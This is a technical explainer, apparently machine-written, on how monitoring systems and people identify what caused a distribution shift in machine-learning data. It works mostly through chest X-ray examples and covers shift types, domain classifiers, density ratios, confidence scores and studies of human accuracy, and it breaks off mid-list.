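# How well people identify the cause of a distribution shift from example inputs

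## What it means to identify the cause of a shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Monitoring software can compare the two and raise an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain, but the alarm doesn't indicate the cause. Some systems therefore also show a person a few of the new inputs so that the person can try to work out what changed. Few studies have measured how often people succeed.

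For example, a hospital might use a classifier trained on images from one make of scanner to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The hospital then replaces the scanner, and a week later a monitoring alarm goes off. An engineer who hasn't been told about the replacement opens the monitoring page and finds twenty images that an algorithm has ranked as the most typical of the new data. The images look dark. Several show a hazy patch on the lung, and two show a pacemaker.

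The developers' X-rays are the *source data*, and the X-rays the hospital has taken since are the *target data*. We write x for an image and y for its correct label, which here is "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". p(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, and p(y) describes how often each diagnosis occurs. p(y|x) is the probability of a diagnosis given the image, and p(x|y) describes how often each kind of image occurs among patients with a given diagnosis. The common types of shift differ in which of these distributions changes.

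### The types of shift

In a *covariate shift*, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, the images get darker, but the same signs in an image still point to the same diagnosis. In a *label shift*, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same, as when a winter epidemic triples the share of patients with pneumonia but their lungs look like those of last year's pneumonia patients. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compares methods for detecting shift, writes the target distribution as q(x)p(y|x) for covariate shift and q(y)p(x|y) for label shift.

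Label shift also changes p(y|x). Suppose that 10% of the source patients have pneumonia, and that a hazy patch shows up in the images of 80% of them and 10% of the other patients. Then 17% of all images are hazy, and 47% of the hazy images come from patients with pneumonia. If the epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 30% and the rate of hazy patches within each group stays the same, 31% of the images are hazy, and 77% of those come from patients with pneumonia.

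The other two types concern the content of the input. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split an input into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not. A *semantic shift* changes the distribution of the semantic features. The clearest case is the arrival of a class that had probability zero in the source data, as when the hospital admits its first tuberculosis patients and the classifier has no such label. A *background shift* changes the distribution of the background features, and therefore p(x), as when the new scanner prints a different marker in the corner of each image. Arora and colleagues accept that both shifts may happen at once, and they classify such cases by the more prominent shift. They also assume that the two sets of features are independent of each other. Hospital data can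 break that assumption, for instance if staff use a portable scanner mainly for patients too ill to stand.

### One scanner, several names

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, complained that researchers used different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts. Their attempt to settle the matter did not hold. "Semantic shift" alone has at least four meanings in later work:

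- Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat semantic shift and label shift as one thing, a change in p(y), so the epidemic and the first tuberculosis patient fall under one heading.
- *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) keeps the term for new classes and attributes label shift to reweighting, later editing or mislabelling.
- Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, merge semantic shift with "concept shift" and define it as a change in p(y|x). By that definition the epidemic qualifies as well, though their own example is a fox that turns up before a classifier of cats and dogs.
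- *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines the types by image frequency: a change in the coarse component of the image is semantic, and a change in the fine detail that accompanies it is covariate. Read literally, that makes a uniform darkening a semantic shift, since overall brightness belongs to the coarse component.

Papers also differ on how to classify the shift caused by a new scanner. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only in problems where the input determines the label, as when a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In medical diagnosis, they hold that the label determines the input, since the disease produces the symptoms. A scanner that changes how both sick and healthy chests look changes p(x|y) but not p(y), which is concept shift under their scheme. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in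 Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses the same scheme but treats predicting labels from medical images as a problem where the input determines the label, so it lists differences between scanners under covariate shift.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, determine which reading applies by asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It might have changed a radiologist's visual judgement, but it would not have changed a laboratory result. The name for the shift in the engineer's case can therefore depend on how the developers obtained their labels, even if the images are identical. Castro and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a third variable, the patient's true anatomy. They call a change in how the machine renders that anatomy *acquisition shift*, however the label was obtained. *RAISE* (2023), a set of proposals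 for the safe use of AI in radiology, classifies new scanners under "data drift".

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) define label shift as a change in p(y) with p(y|x) preserved. But if p(y|x) stays fixed, p(y) can change only if p(x) changes, so every label shift would also be a covariate shift. The definition is probably a slip, because their method resamples the source images by diagnosis until the proportions match the target data, which makes sense only if p(x|y) is fixed. The slip still matters for testing people, because whether an engineer is right to answer "covariate shift" may depend on which paper's definitions are used.

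### Four questions behind one alarm

The alarm is only for *detection*, which means determining whether the data have changed at all. *Identification* means determining what changed. Two further tasks are determining whether the change lowers the model's accuracy and what event in the world produced it. Rabanser and colleagues treat the first three as separate goals, and say they work mainly on detection and make only preliminary attempts at the other two.

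A detector's score can be high whether or not a shift harms the model, so an engineer can't tell from the score alone which shifts to worry about. Arora and colleagues trained one model to judge whether film reviews were positive, then gave it reviews of businesses. A detector could tell the new reviews from the old almost perfectly, scoring 98.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is flawless, yet the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.4%. They trained another model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then moved it to a dataset from a different domain. The detector scored 94.6, and the model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%.

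Drift and performance are also loosely linked in chest X-rays. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) tracked chest X-rays over 18 months that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and its monitor detected the change in the data. Performance on pneumonia and atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) rose slightly. Performance on pneumothorax (air around the lung) varied so much, even in the reference data, that the paper could not show whether the drift affected it.

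Identifying the cause of a shift matters because different causes need different remedies, and the wrong remedy can make the model worse. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that engineers can often correct for a change in disease prevalence just by recalibrating the model's outputs. The same adjustment may badly damage calibration when the images themselves have changed, and methods that harmonise images across scanners fail when prevalence has changed.

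### What "cause" can mean

The engineer could reasonably give the cause of the alarm as "the images are darker", "covariate shift" or "somebody installed a new scanner". All three may be true, but they are different kinds of answer, and it takes different evidence to confirm or rule out each one.

| Sense of "cause" | Example answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible property | "The images are darker" | Source and target images side by side |
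| Statistical type | "Covariate shift" | Correct labels for target images, or an assumption about what stayed fixed |
| Event | "A new scanner" | Purchase records, maintenance logs, image metadata |

Flagged images give direct evidence only about the first row. The hazy patches show the difficulty with the second. The engineer finds them in 31% of the target images, up from 17%. The epidemic, with 30% of patients ill, would produce exactly that figure. So would a covariate shift in which hazy images became more common for some other reason and 47% of them still came from patients with pneumonia, but then only about 16% of patients would be ill. The engineer would see the same images in either case. Tasche (2023) states the general result: when different joint distributions of inputs and labels match the observed inputs equally well, the analyst needs an outside assumption, often a causal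 one, to choose between them. The arrival of a new class is a partial exception, since a viewer who knows the model's list of labels and can recognise tuberculosis may see at once that an image fits none of them.

The event that caused a shift is even harder to identify from example inputs. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list sources of covariate shift that include cameras that produce blurred images, mountings that degrade and vibrate, and more fog than the designers planned for. Any of these could explain a set of blurred images. Moreno-Torres and colleagues likewise distinguish such factors from the shift they cause. In medical imaging, Castro and colleagues argue that analysts can generally work out the causal structure only if they know how the data were produced, including who the patients were,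 which device took the images and who wrote the labels. Several events may also coincide, as in their example of a model trained on high-resolution brain scans of mostly older patients and then used in clinics with weaker scanners and a different mix of ages.

Automatic methods have the same limitation. The framework of Roschewitz and colleagues can distinguish a change in disease prevalence from a change in the images, but it cannot determine whether the images changed because of the scanner or the patients, so they suggest adding metadata. *CheXstray* (Soin, 2022), a monitoring workflow for chest X-rays, does this by combining the image's appearance and the model's outputs with the DICOM metadata, the standard record stored with each medical image. But metadata cover only what somebody chose to record, and the engineer might learn more from the new manufacturer's marker burned into the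 image than from any database field.

Even visible properties cannot always be identified from individual images, because some belong only to the set as a whole. PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays, comes from two scanners in a ratio of 40 to 60, and Roschewitz and colleagues create shifts by changing that ratio. Every image in the altered set is still of a familiar kind. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts a covariate shift only when an image differs in some covariate from every training image, so this change would not count as one. Twenty images that an algorithm chose as typical of the shift cannot show the new ratio.

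### How to score an answer

To measure identification, researchers need to know the true cause, so they usually create the shift themselves. They can then offer a list of possible causes and count correct choices. Roschewitz and colleagues score their algorithm this way, by the share of 200 random samples in which it names the right type of shift. With 500 target images, it averaged 85% on changes in disease prevalence and 89% on changes of scanner.

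When people choose the cause from a list, their score means little unless it is compared with the score expected from guessing. If four options are each correct equally often, someone who guesses gets five out of twenty right on average and nine or more right about 4% of the time, so evidence of skill starts at roughly nine. If one option is correct more often than the others, someone who always picks it will score above 25% without looking at any images. A list also makes the task easier, because it suggests causes, such as a new scanner, that an engineer might never have thought of.

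Free description removes that help and is closer to the real job. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked participants to write down up to five differences between two sets of face photographs. They measured *recall* (the share of real changes found), *precision* (the share of reported changes that are real) and the number of *false reports*. Say the new scanner makes images darker, lowers their contrast and alters the corner marker. The engineer reports darker images, a new marker, more pacemakers and more haze. Recall is two out of three, precision is two out of four, and there are two false reports.

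Recall and precision need to be reported together, because a participant who lists everything imaginable will have high recall, and one who names only the most obvious change will have perfect precision. In *DeepLens*, a tool for inspecting text data, Song, Wang and colleagues (2023) counted how many types of shift each participant correctly found. This count rewards making many guesses unless wrong answers are reported too. The number of answers allowed also affects the scores. In one of Olson and colleagues' two tasks, only two changes were real (hats and facial hair), so a participant who used all five lines could not exceed a precision of 40%. Scorers must also decide whether "underexposed" matches "darker", and whether "different equipment" deserves credit when the answer key lists only visible properties.

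A fair test also includes trials in which nothing has changed. Any ranking has a top twenty, even when source and target data come from the same pool, and a person who looks long enough will nearly always find something those twenty images have in common. An engineer who names a difference in 18 of 20 trials with a shift and in 16 of 20 without one has shown very little ability to tell the two apart, although the first result alone would look excellent.

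Trials with no shift are also realistic. Statistical tests commonly run at a 5% false alarm rate, so a monitor that tests unchanged data every day will raise about 18 false alarms a year. Rabanser and colleagues include the no-shift case when they test detection algorithms. Roschewitz and colleagues do the same and find false alarm rates close to 5% on most of their datasets and somewhat higher on mammograms. Olson and colleagues gave their human participants two tasks, and both contained a shift. The participants' false reports therefore came from tasks with a real shift to find, and the study did not measure how often the same people would report a change in unchanged data.

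## How the flagged examples are chosen

An algorithm scores every target image, and the monitoring page shows the engineer the twenty X-rays with the highest scores. Different scoring methods favour different images, so the choice of method limits what the engineer can find out. If the score mainly reflects image quality, the page will fill with dark images even if the first tuberculosis patients arrived in the same week.

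### The domain classifier

Rabanser and colleagues get their examples from a *domain classifier*, a model that learns to tell source inputs from target inputs. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 images of each kind. The method then runs as follows:

1. Split the source images at random into two halves, and do the same with the target images.
2. Train a classifier on one half of each, with 0 as the right answer for source images and 1 for target images. The diagnoses play no part.
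3. Run the classifier on the 1,000 held-back images and count its correct answers. If nothing has changed, it can only guess, and the count follows a binomial distribution centred on 500. At the usual 5% level, 532 or more correct answers count as evidence of a shift.
4. If the test is significant, rank the target images by c(x), the probability that the classifier assigns to "target", and show the user the top ones.

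The test needs held-back images because a large network can memorise its training images and label them perfectly even when the source and target images come from the same pool. The 50% benchmark assumes equal numbers of each. If nine images in ten were source images, a classifier that labelled every image "source" would be right 90% of the time.

The idea of reading individual predictions predates *Failing Loudly*. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) proposed that a classifier's probabilities for single examples explain where two distributions differ.

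A high c(x) means that images of this kind have become more common, not that the image is abnormal. Rabanser and colleagues state that their method cannot decide whether any given input is abnormal. In the winter epidemic, hazy images rose from 17% to 31% of the total, so an ideal classifier that looked only at haze would give each hazy image a c(x) of 31/(17 + 31), or about 0.65, even though the source data contain many images like it.

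### How much data the method needs

Rabanser and colleagues created shifts in two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), and counted how often each method detected them. Their main tables give results by type of shift only for the best detectors, so the last three rows below describe a detector that compares the outputs of an ordinary label classifier on source and target images, not the domain classifier.

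| Share of shifts detected, by number of target images | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier, all shifts | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Label-classifier outputs, all shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Large image changes only | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Small noise only | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Removal of images from one class only | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The large image changes combined rotations of up to 90 degrees with displacements and zooms of up to 40%. The class removal dropped 10%, 50% or all of the examples in one class. Since the tests ran at the 5% significance level, a detection rate of 3% to 10% on small noise is hardly distinguishable from false alarms.

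Rabanser and colleagues say the domain classifier "performs badly" at 100 samples or fewer. This is partly because the method uses half its data for training. If the hospital had 100 images of each kind, the classifier would learn from 50 of each and then have to label at least 61 of the other 100 correctly for the test to detect a shift. Counting correct answers also wastes information, because a correct guess at 51% confidence counts as much as one at 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the probabilities themselves and claims a significant gain in power. In *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) instead learn a function that gives each input a number, and test whether the function's average value differs between the two sets.

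As the first two rows show, the label-classifier detector finds more shifts than the domain classifier, but it compares whole distributions and doesn't rank individual images. A team might reasonably use that detector to detect shifts and a domain classifier to choose the examples. With 100 images, however, the detector would often find a shift when the domain classifier had learned almost nothing, so the twenty images shown would be close to a random sample. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this by showing examples only when the domain classifier passes its own test, so they often have none to show for small samples.

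### The claim that the examples help

Rabanser and colleagues write that, across all their experiments, the examples the domain classifier returned "are useful in characterizing the shift." They judged this by inspecting the images themselves, without recruiting participants, and in nearly every case they knew which shift they had created. The main exception is a difference they found in MNIST's handwritten sixes, which they followed up with a separate statistical test.

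In the published NeurIPS reviews of Rabanser and colleagues' paper, one reviewer called the description of this part "rather vague" and judged the work on characterising shifts and their harm "not supported enough" for use in its present form. Another found the same ideas "too preliminary" and asked for a discussion of when they fail. The first reviewer also wrote that they couldn't see why the images in one set of examples were different. This is a single remark about a submitted draft, but it is a case of an expert reader looking at examples of a shift and failing to identify it.

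### The density ratio

The domain classifier is an indirect way of estimating the *density ratio*, which compares how common a kind of image is in the two sets:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Here p describes the source data and q the target data. If images as dark as a given one make up 5% of the source and 40% of the target, then w is 8 based on darkness alone. With equal numbers of training images from each set, an ideal domain classifier outputs c(x) = w(x) / (1 + w(x)), which is 0.89 for that image. Because c increases with w, both scores rank the images in the same order. Olson and colleagues write the ratio as p/q in their main text and as q/p in their appendix. With q/p, a high value marks an image as typical of the target.

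Olson and colleagues estimate the ratio with KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure, which avoids the harder problem of estimating p and q separately. To estimate q/p, it trains a network w to minimise the average of w(x) over the source images minus the average of ln w(x) over the target images. Each possible image x contributes p(x)w(x) − q(x) ln w(x) to that difference, a term that is smallest when w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

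Their appendix compares scores on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes. In each of 80 trials, they restricted the training faces to those with, or those without, one attribute, and measured how well each score picked out the unfamiliar faces in the test set. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image ranks above a randomly chosen unshifted one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The density ratio reached 0.80 on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It reached 0.74 on features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, and only 0.57 on the original pixels. A general-purpose outlier detector reached only 0.54 on the same ImageNet features, so good features alone were not enough.

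The ratio treats every feature the same, whether or not it is relevant to the diagnosis. This makes it good at revealing background shifts, but it also lets one obvious change hide another. If the new scanner prints its marker on every image, and no source image has that marker, a classifier can give every target image a c(x) close to 1 from the marker alone. The order of the target images then carries little information about anything else, and the tuberculosis patients reach the top twenty mostly by chance.

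### Low confidence

A monitor can also use the deployed model itself and flag the inputs about which it is least sure:

u(x) = 1 − max p(y|x)

The maximum runs over the possible labels. If the pneumonia classifier gives an image a 55% chance of "pneumonia" and a 45% chance of "no pneumonia", u is 0.45. Computing the score doesn't require a second model or a collection of target images, so the monitor can compute it for a single X-ray as soon as it arrives.

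But it tends to miss background shifts. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* derives the reason from its definition of background features. If s is an input's semantic features and b is its background features, p(y|x) is proportional to p(s|y) p(b|y) p(y), and p(b|y) cancels because it is the same for every y. A perfect classifier would therefore be equally confident with the old marker in the corner and with the new one. Real networks sometimes rely on background features, and when they do, their confidence may change.

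Arora and colleagues tested this on text by comparing confidence with a language model's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the source data. When the new texts came from unseen classes, confidence did better, with AUROCs (here out of 100) of 78.9 against 60.2 on news topics and 88.8 against 75.4 on encyclopedia entries. When the domain changed but the task stayed the same, perplexity did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Perplexity scored 98.7 at telling film reviews from business reviews, while confidence scored 57.5.

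They also estimated the best achievable result by training a simple classifier on word counts from both sets, which is in effect a domain classifier. It scored at least 96.7 on every change of domain. On the new classes, it scored 99.6 for the encyclopedia entries but 72.0 for the news topics, below the score for plain confidence. So a domain classifier is not always the better choice when the engineer suspects a new class.

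Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an input belongs to a new class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that uncertainty about which label fits differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the source distribution. A model that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane confidently if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two. But an ordinary photograph with several objects gets low confidence because several labels are correct. When the researchers compared such photographs with images of new classes, AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, confidence-based scores missed over 60% of out-of-distribution images on average when the threshold was set to pass 95% of normal images.

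Results on images also complicate the division that Arora and colleagues found in text. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a test set selected by hand to remove accidental differences in appearance, shows that many modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. In the CelebA trials of Olson and colleagues, low confidence scored 0.55, but their classifier predicted whether a face was male, and most of the 80 shifts concerned other attributes. By the argument above, a shift in an attribute such as hat-wearing should have had little effect on the classifier's confidence.

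Flagging inputs that are rare in the source data, as the perplexity score does, has a different problem, which is that some of those inputs are even rarer in the target. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement that follows a bell curve around 0 in the source and around 2 in the target, both with standard deviation 1. The values 3 and −3 are equally rare in the source. Yet w(3) is about 55 and w(−3) is about 0.0003, so 3 is far more typical of the target, while −3 is far more typical of the source. A page of the inputs that are rarest in the source would mix both kinds.

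### Rankings from 2026

Rabanser and colleagues briefly tried to find the images whose removal would most increase the test's p-value, and called the results "unremarkable". Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, got further with a related idea. They turn each image into a list of features with a pretrained network, average the features within each set, and compute

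S = nm/(n + m) · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

where n and m are the sizes of the sets and μ₁ and μ₂ their average features. The score of an image is S minus the value of S without that image. A positive score means that the image pushes the two sets apart.

The first test of the typicality score compared 200 squares with a mix of 40 squares and 160 ellipses. As intended, the median score was above zero for the ellipses and below zero for the squares in the mix. The second test compared 200 healthy retinas with 200 that showed diabetic eye disease. Scores tended to rise with severity, and mild cases often scored below zero. A viewer who saw only the top-ranked images would see severe disease and might conclude that the second set contained nothing else. Any ranking by typicality carries this risk because it favours the cases that differ most.

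Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, waste less data by repeatedly drawing a random sample with replacement instead of splitting the data in half once. For each draw, they train a model on the sample to tell "before" from "after" and score the inputs left out. Each left-out input gets one p-value for "before" and another for "after", based on how its score ranks among the left-out inputs from that period. They keep the smaller p-value, since a small value lets them rule out one of the periods, and take the median over all draws.

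Their hardest test mixed photographs of tench, a kind of fish, with photographs of other things. The tench's heads were turned one way before the change and the other way after it, while the other photographs stayed the same. No method did better than chance until the sample reached 250 images from each period, with 98 of the 500 showing the change. Straight boundaries perfectly separated the groups in the features from their pretrained network, so the methods had failed on smaller samples because they had too few examples.

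### Shifts that show only in the set

Some shifts are not visible in individual inputs, however those inputs are ranked. *Score Distributions, Not Cells* (2026), which deals with experiments on single cells, notes that a test may reliably tell two sets apart even though a single draw can rarely be assigned to either. If two bell curves lie 0.2 standard deviations apart, a test on 1,000 values from each gives an average p-value near zero, but the best possible guess about which curve a single value came from is right only 54% of the time. Even a value of 2.5, near the top of a ranking by value, is only 1.6 times as likely under the second curve as under the first. If X-rays had become darker by that amount, an alarm would be justified, but the twenty darkest images would look much like the twenty darkest of the year before.

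*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) found a similar contrast when testing for a shift between two collections of aerial photographs. One of their batch tests had a high detection rate with only 16 images per batch. But none of the six scores they tried on single images exceeded an AUROC of 0.773, and low confidence reached 0.724.

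Locating a change can take far more data than detecting it, even in a simple table of categories. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) simulates data with five categories, two of which drift. With 500 observations in each set, the test decisively rejects the hypothesis of no drift, but the method identifies exactly the right two categories only 61% of the time, compared with 98% with 5,000 observations.

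### How many flagged images show the shift

Even a good score will flag some images that have nothing to do with the shift. Let π be the share of target images that show the shift, T the share of those that the algorithm flags, and F the share of the other target images that it flags by mistake. The *purity* of the flagged set, meaning the share that really shows the shift, is

purity = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

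Suppose the algorithm flags half of the tuberculosis images (T = 0.5) and 5% of the others (F = 0.05). If tuberculosis patients make up 10% of the new images, purity is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045), or 53%, and about 10.5 of twenty flagged images show the disease. If they make up 1%, purity falls to 9%, and fewer than two of the twenty do. Twenty images picked at random would include, on average, two tuberculosis cases at 10% and 0.2 at 1%, so the algorithm helps a great deal in both situations, but at 1% the disease still doesn't stand out among the images the engineer sees.

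Li and colleagues' results for flagging images by low confidence correspond to a false-positive rate (F) of 0.05 and an average true-positive rate (T) below 0.4. At those rates, fewer than 9.5 of twenty flagged images would show the shift on average if 10% of all images did (π = 10%), and no more than 1.5 would if 1% did.

The odds that a flagged image shows the shift equal π/(1 − π) times T/F. For half the page to show a shift that affects 1% of images, the algorithm has to flag shifted images 99 times as often as the rest (T/F = 99). A page that displays only the top twenty of several thousand images uses a very strict threshold, and T/F may be much higher there than at F = 0.05. We can't tell from AUROC whether it is, because AUROC averages over the whole ranking.

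A small π also makes the ranking harder to learn. Suppose the target data are the old mixture plus a share π of new images, and one kind of image is 50 times as common among the new images as in the source. Then w(x) = (1 − π) + 50π for that kind. With π at 10%, w is 5.9 and an ideal domain classifier gives such an image a c(x) of 0.86. With π at 1%, w is 1.49 and c(x) is 0.60, which a classifier with limited training data can easily fail to distinguish from noise. Rabanser and colleagues found that the label-classifier detector caught 84% of shifts at 1,000 images when every image had changed, and 54% when one in ten had. They suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may work better when only some images have changed.

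### What has disappeared from the data

Suppose instead that the alarm went off because the children's ward moved to another hospital. Children supplied 10% of the source images and none of the target images. Every kind of adult image has therefore become more common by a factor of 1/0.9, so w is 1.11 for every target image. An ideal domain classifier gives each one a c(x) of 0.53, which makes their order arbitrary. The children's images would reveal the change, but they have w = 0 and don't appear in the target data.

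To notice that the twenty images include no children, the engineer would have to think of children in the first place. Even then, their absence might be chance, since a random twenty would include no children 12% of the time if the ward were still open. Choosing images by low confidence doesn't help, because only images that have arrived can be scored.

The remedy is to rank the source images as well and show those with the lowest w. With a good classifier, a second panel would then show children's X-rays, which the engineer could compare with the panel of adults. This also works if children only become rarer. If they fell from 10% to 5% of images, their w would be 0.5, and they would still tend to come first in the second panel.

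Rabanser and colleagues note that the domain classifier can rank examples by how confidently it assigns them to the source. To reveal missing cases, though, those examples have to come from the source data. If the target images show only adults, even the most source-like ones will too. Javanbakhat and colleagues score both sets, as do Hinder and colleagues. This matters in Hinder and colleagues' tench example, where a viewer who sees only the later photographs can't tell that the fish, which all face one way, used to face the other.

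A single flagged image can also be compared with source images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) gives the example of an oddly written 5 that a model classified as a 0. Its method displays the digit beside the nearest training examples of a 0, which look quite different, and the nearest from any other class, which are 5s. A person can then see that the digit belongs to a familiar class but is written in an unusual style. The paper offers this as an illustration and doesn't test it on users. Olson and colleagues built their interface for participants around similar comparisons. These comparisons help a viewer see what is unusual about an image that has arrived, but they don't reveal the closed ward, because the nearest source images to an adult's X-ray are X-rays of other adults.

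## Which shifts people can see

Even if the ranking works and every X-ray on the monitoring page shows the shift, the engineer still has to notice it. A pacemaker is visible in a single image, but a slight darkening is visible only when the engineer compares many new images with many old ones. Even then, people miss some differences that a neural network detects easily. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as guessing which collection a photograph belongs to.

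### A new class

One image can be enough to reveal a new class, such as tuberculosis, to a viewer who recognises it.

People can recognise familiar things from very little detail. *How Low Can You Go?* (Searston, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Torralba (2009) in which 28 participants sorted photographs into 12 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and forests. At 32 by 32 pixels, they chose correctly 81.8% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing. The paper also cites work in which radiologists picked out abnormal mammograms after a half-second glimpse.

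But Torralba's participants chose from a fixed list. Noticing that an image fits nothing on the list is a different task, and it gets harder when the new class resembles an old one. An experiment by Searston and colleagues gives an idea of the difficulty. They showed 50 psychology students pairs of pictures and asked whether both came from the same category, without showing them the category names. The pictures were birds (hawks or owls), faces (male or female) and paintings (cubist or impressionist). With the sharpest pictures (128 by 128 pixels), the students scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

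The students also answered "different" more readily than "same", possibly because two hawks of different species do look different and nobody had told the students which differences counted. An engineer who doesn't know the classifier's labels has much the same problem. An engineer who knows them may still be unable to tell tuberculosis from pneumonia on an X-ray, so the hospital would need a radiologist to look at the page.

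### Style

Searston and colleagues define "style" as the way colour, brightness and layout vary together across a set of images. They tested how well people can use style alone by shrinking the birds, faces and paintings to eight sizes, down to a single pixel, and then enlarging them all to fill the same area. At 2 by 2 pixels, where each image is just four coloured squares, the students scored 0.56, reliably better than guessing. They scored 0.67 at 32 by 32. At one pixel they scored 0.53, and whether that beats guessing depends on which statistical test is used. So people can pick up overall colour and layout without recognising anything, but the effect is small. The scores combine all three kinds of picture, so they don't show how well people distinguish styles of painting.

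Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, set a task closer to the engineer's. They took images from three large web collections: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, which pairs internet images with text; and DataComp, drawn from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They trained a network on a million images from each collection to identify which collection an image came from. On new images it was right 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they trained a network to tell apart three sets drawn at random from the same collection, and it did no better than chance on new images.

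Liu and He then gave the three-collection task to 20 volunteer researchers with a background in machine learning. Each volunteer classified 100 images one at a time, with no time limit, and could browse as many labelled training images as they liked. Their mean accuracy was 45.4%. Eleven scored between 40% and 45%, seven between 45% and 50%, and only two above 50%. The 14 volunteers with experience in computer vision research did no better on average than the rest. Fifteen of the 20 called the task difficult, and none called it easy.

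The volunteers did see something. The median score was 44%, and someone who guessed would score that high only about 2% of the time. When Liu and He asked which patterns they had used, the answers included:

- **YFCC:** people (six mentions), scenery (three), high resolution (two), natural lighting, weddings and sport
- **CC:** cartoons (two), products, logos, furniture, bright colours and clean backgrounds
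- **DataComp:** white backgrounds (three), single items (two), products (two), text (two), advertisements and cartoons

A white background is a useful cue that is visible in a single image. Many other cues don't distinguish the collections. Volunteers named products, cartoons and clean backgrounds for both CC and DataComp, and Liu and He point out that all three collections contain people.

Those scores are for single images, but the engineer sees twenty at once. Suppose a viewer sees twenty images, all from one collection, and guesses the source of each with 45.4% accuracy, with wrong guesses split evenly between the other two collections. The viewer's most frequent guess would then be right about 75% of the time, or about 97% with 100 images. So a cue that is weak in each image can be quite strong in a set. But the engineer has to put the difference into words, whereas the volunteers only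 had to match images to labelled samples of all three collections.

A change of style can also be too slight to see. The handwritten digits in MNIST come with a standard split into training and test images that is supposed to be random, but Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the two sets. Many of the images that their domain classifier ranked highest were sixes, so they compared the average training six with the average test six, pixel by pixel. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and better centred. A statistical test gave p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is the usual 5% divided by the 784 pixels in each image. Yet Rabanser and colleagues write that the shift "does not look particularly significant to the human eye", and their check for harm rated it harmless.

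If the test compared about 5,000 training sixes with about 1,000 test sixes, that p-value corresponds to a gap of about 12 percentage points at the most affected pixel. For example, 50% of the training sixes and 62% of the test sixes might have ink there. That difference is too small to see in twenty digits. The researchers found the right digit from the flagged examples, but they needed the averages to learn how it had changed. Someone who looked only at the flagged examples might well have concluded that the test set contained more sixes.

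### Resolution and compression

Liu and He's smallest network had only about 7,000 adjustable parameters, yet it scored 72.4%. It seemed odd that such a simple network could beat experts at a task that was supposed to depend on understanding pictures, so Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, looked for a simpler cue and found one in image size. Most images about 100 pixels across come from DataComp, while CC is the most common source at around 640 pixels. Networks usually need inputs of a fixed size, so software first resizes every image, here to 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing leaves faint traces in the fine detail, and these traces depend on the original size.

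Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the same three collections. On ordinary images, the networks scored between 84% and 87%. The researchers then ran several controls:

- **Meaningless textures.** They generated 1,000 abstract textures at 100 by 100 pixels and asked the networks which collection each one came from. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. With textures of 640 by 640 pixels, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.
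- **Resizing twice.** They shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224, which weakens the traces of the original size. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.
- **Residual images.** They shrank each image to 224 by 224, returned it to its original size and kept only the difference between the result and the original. Networks trained on these differences scored between 88% and 89%, better than on the full images.
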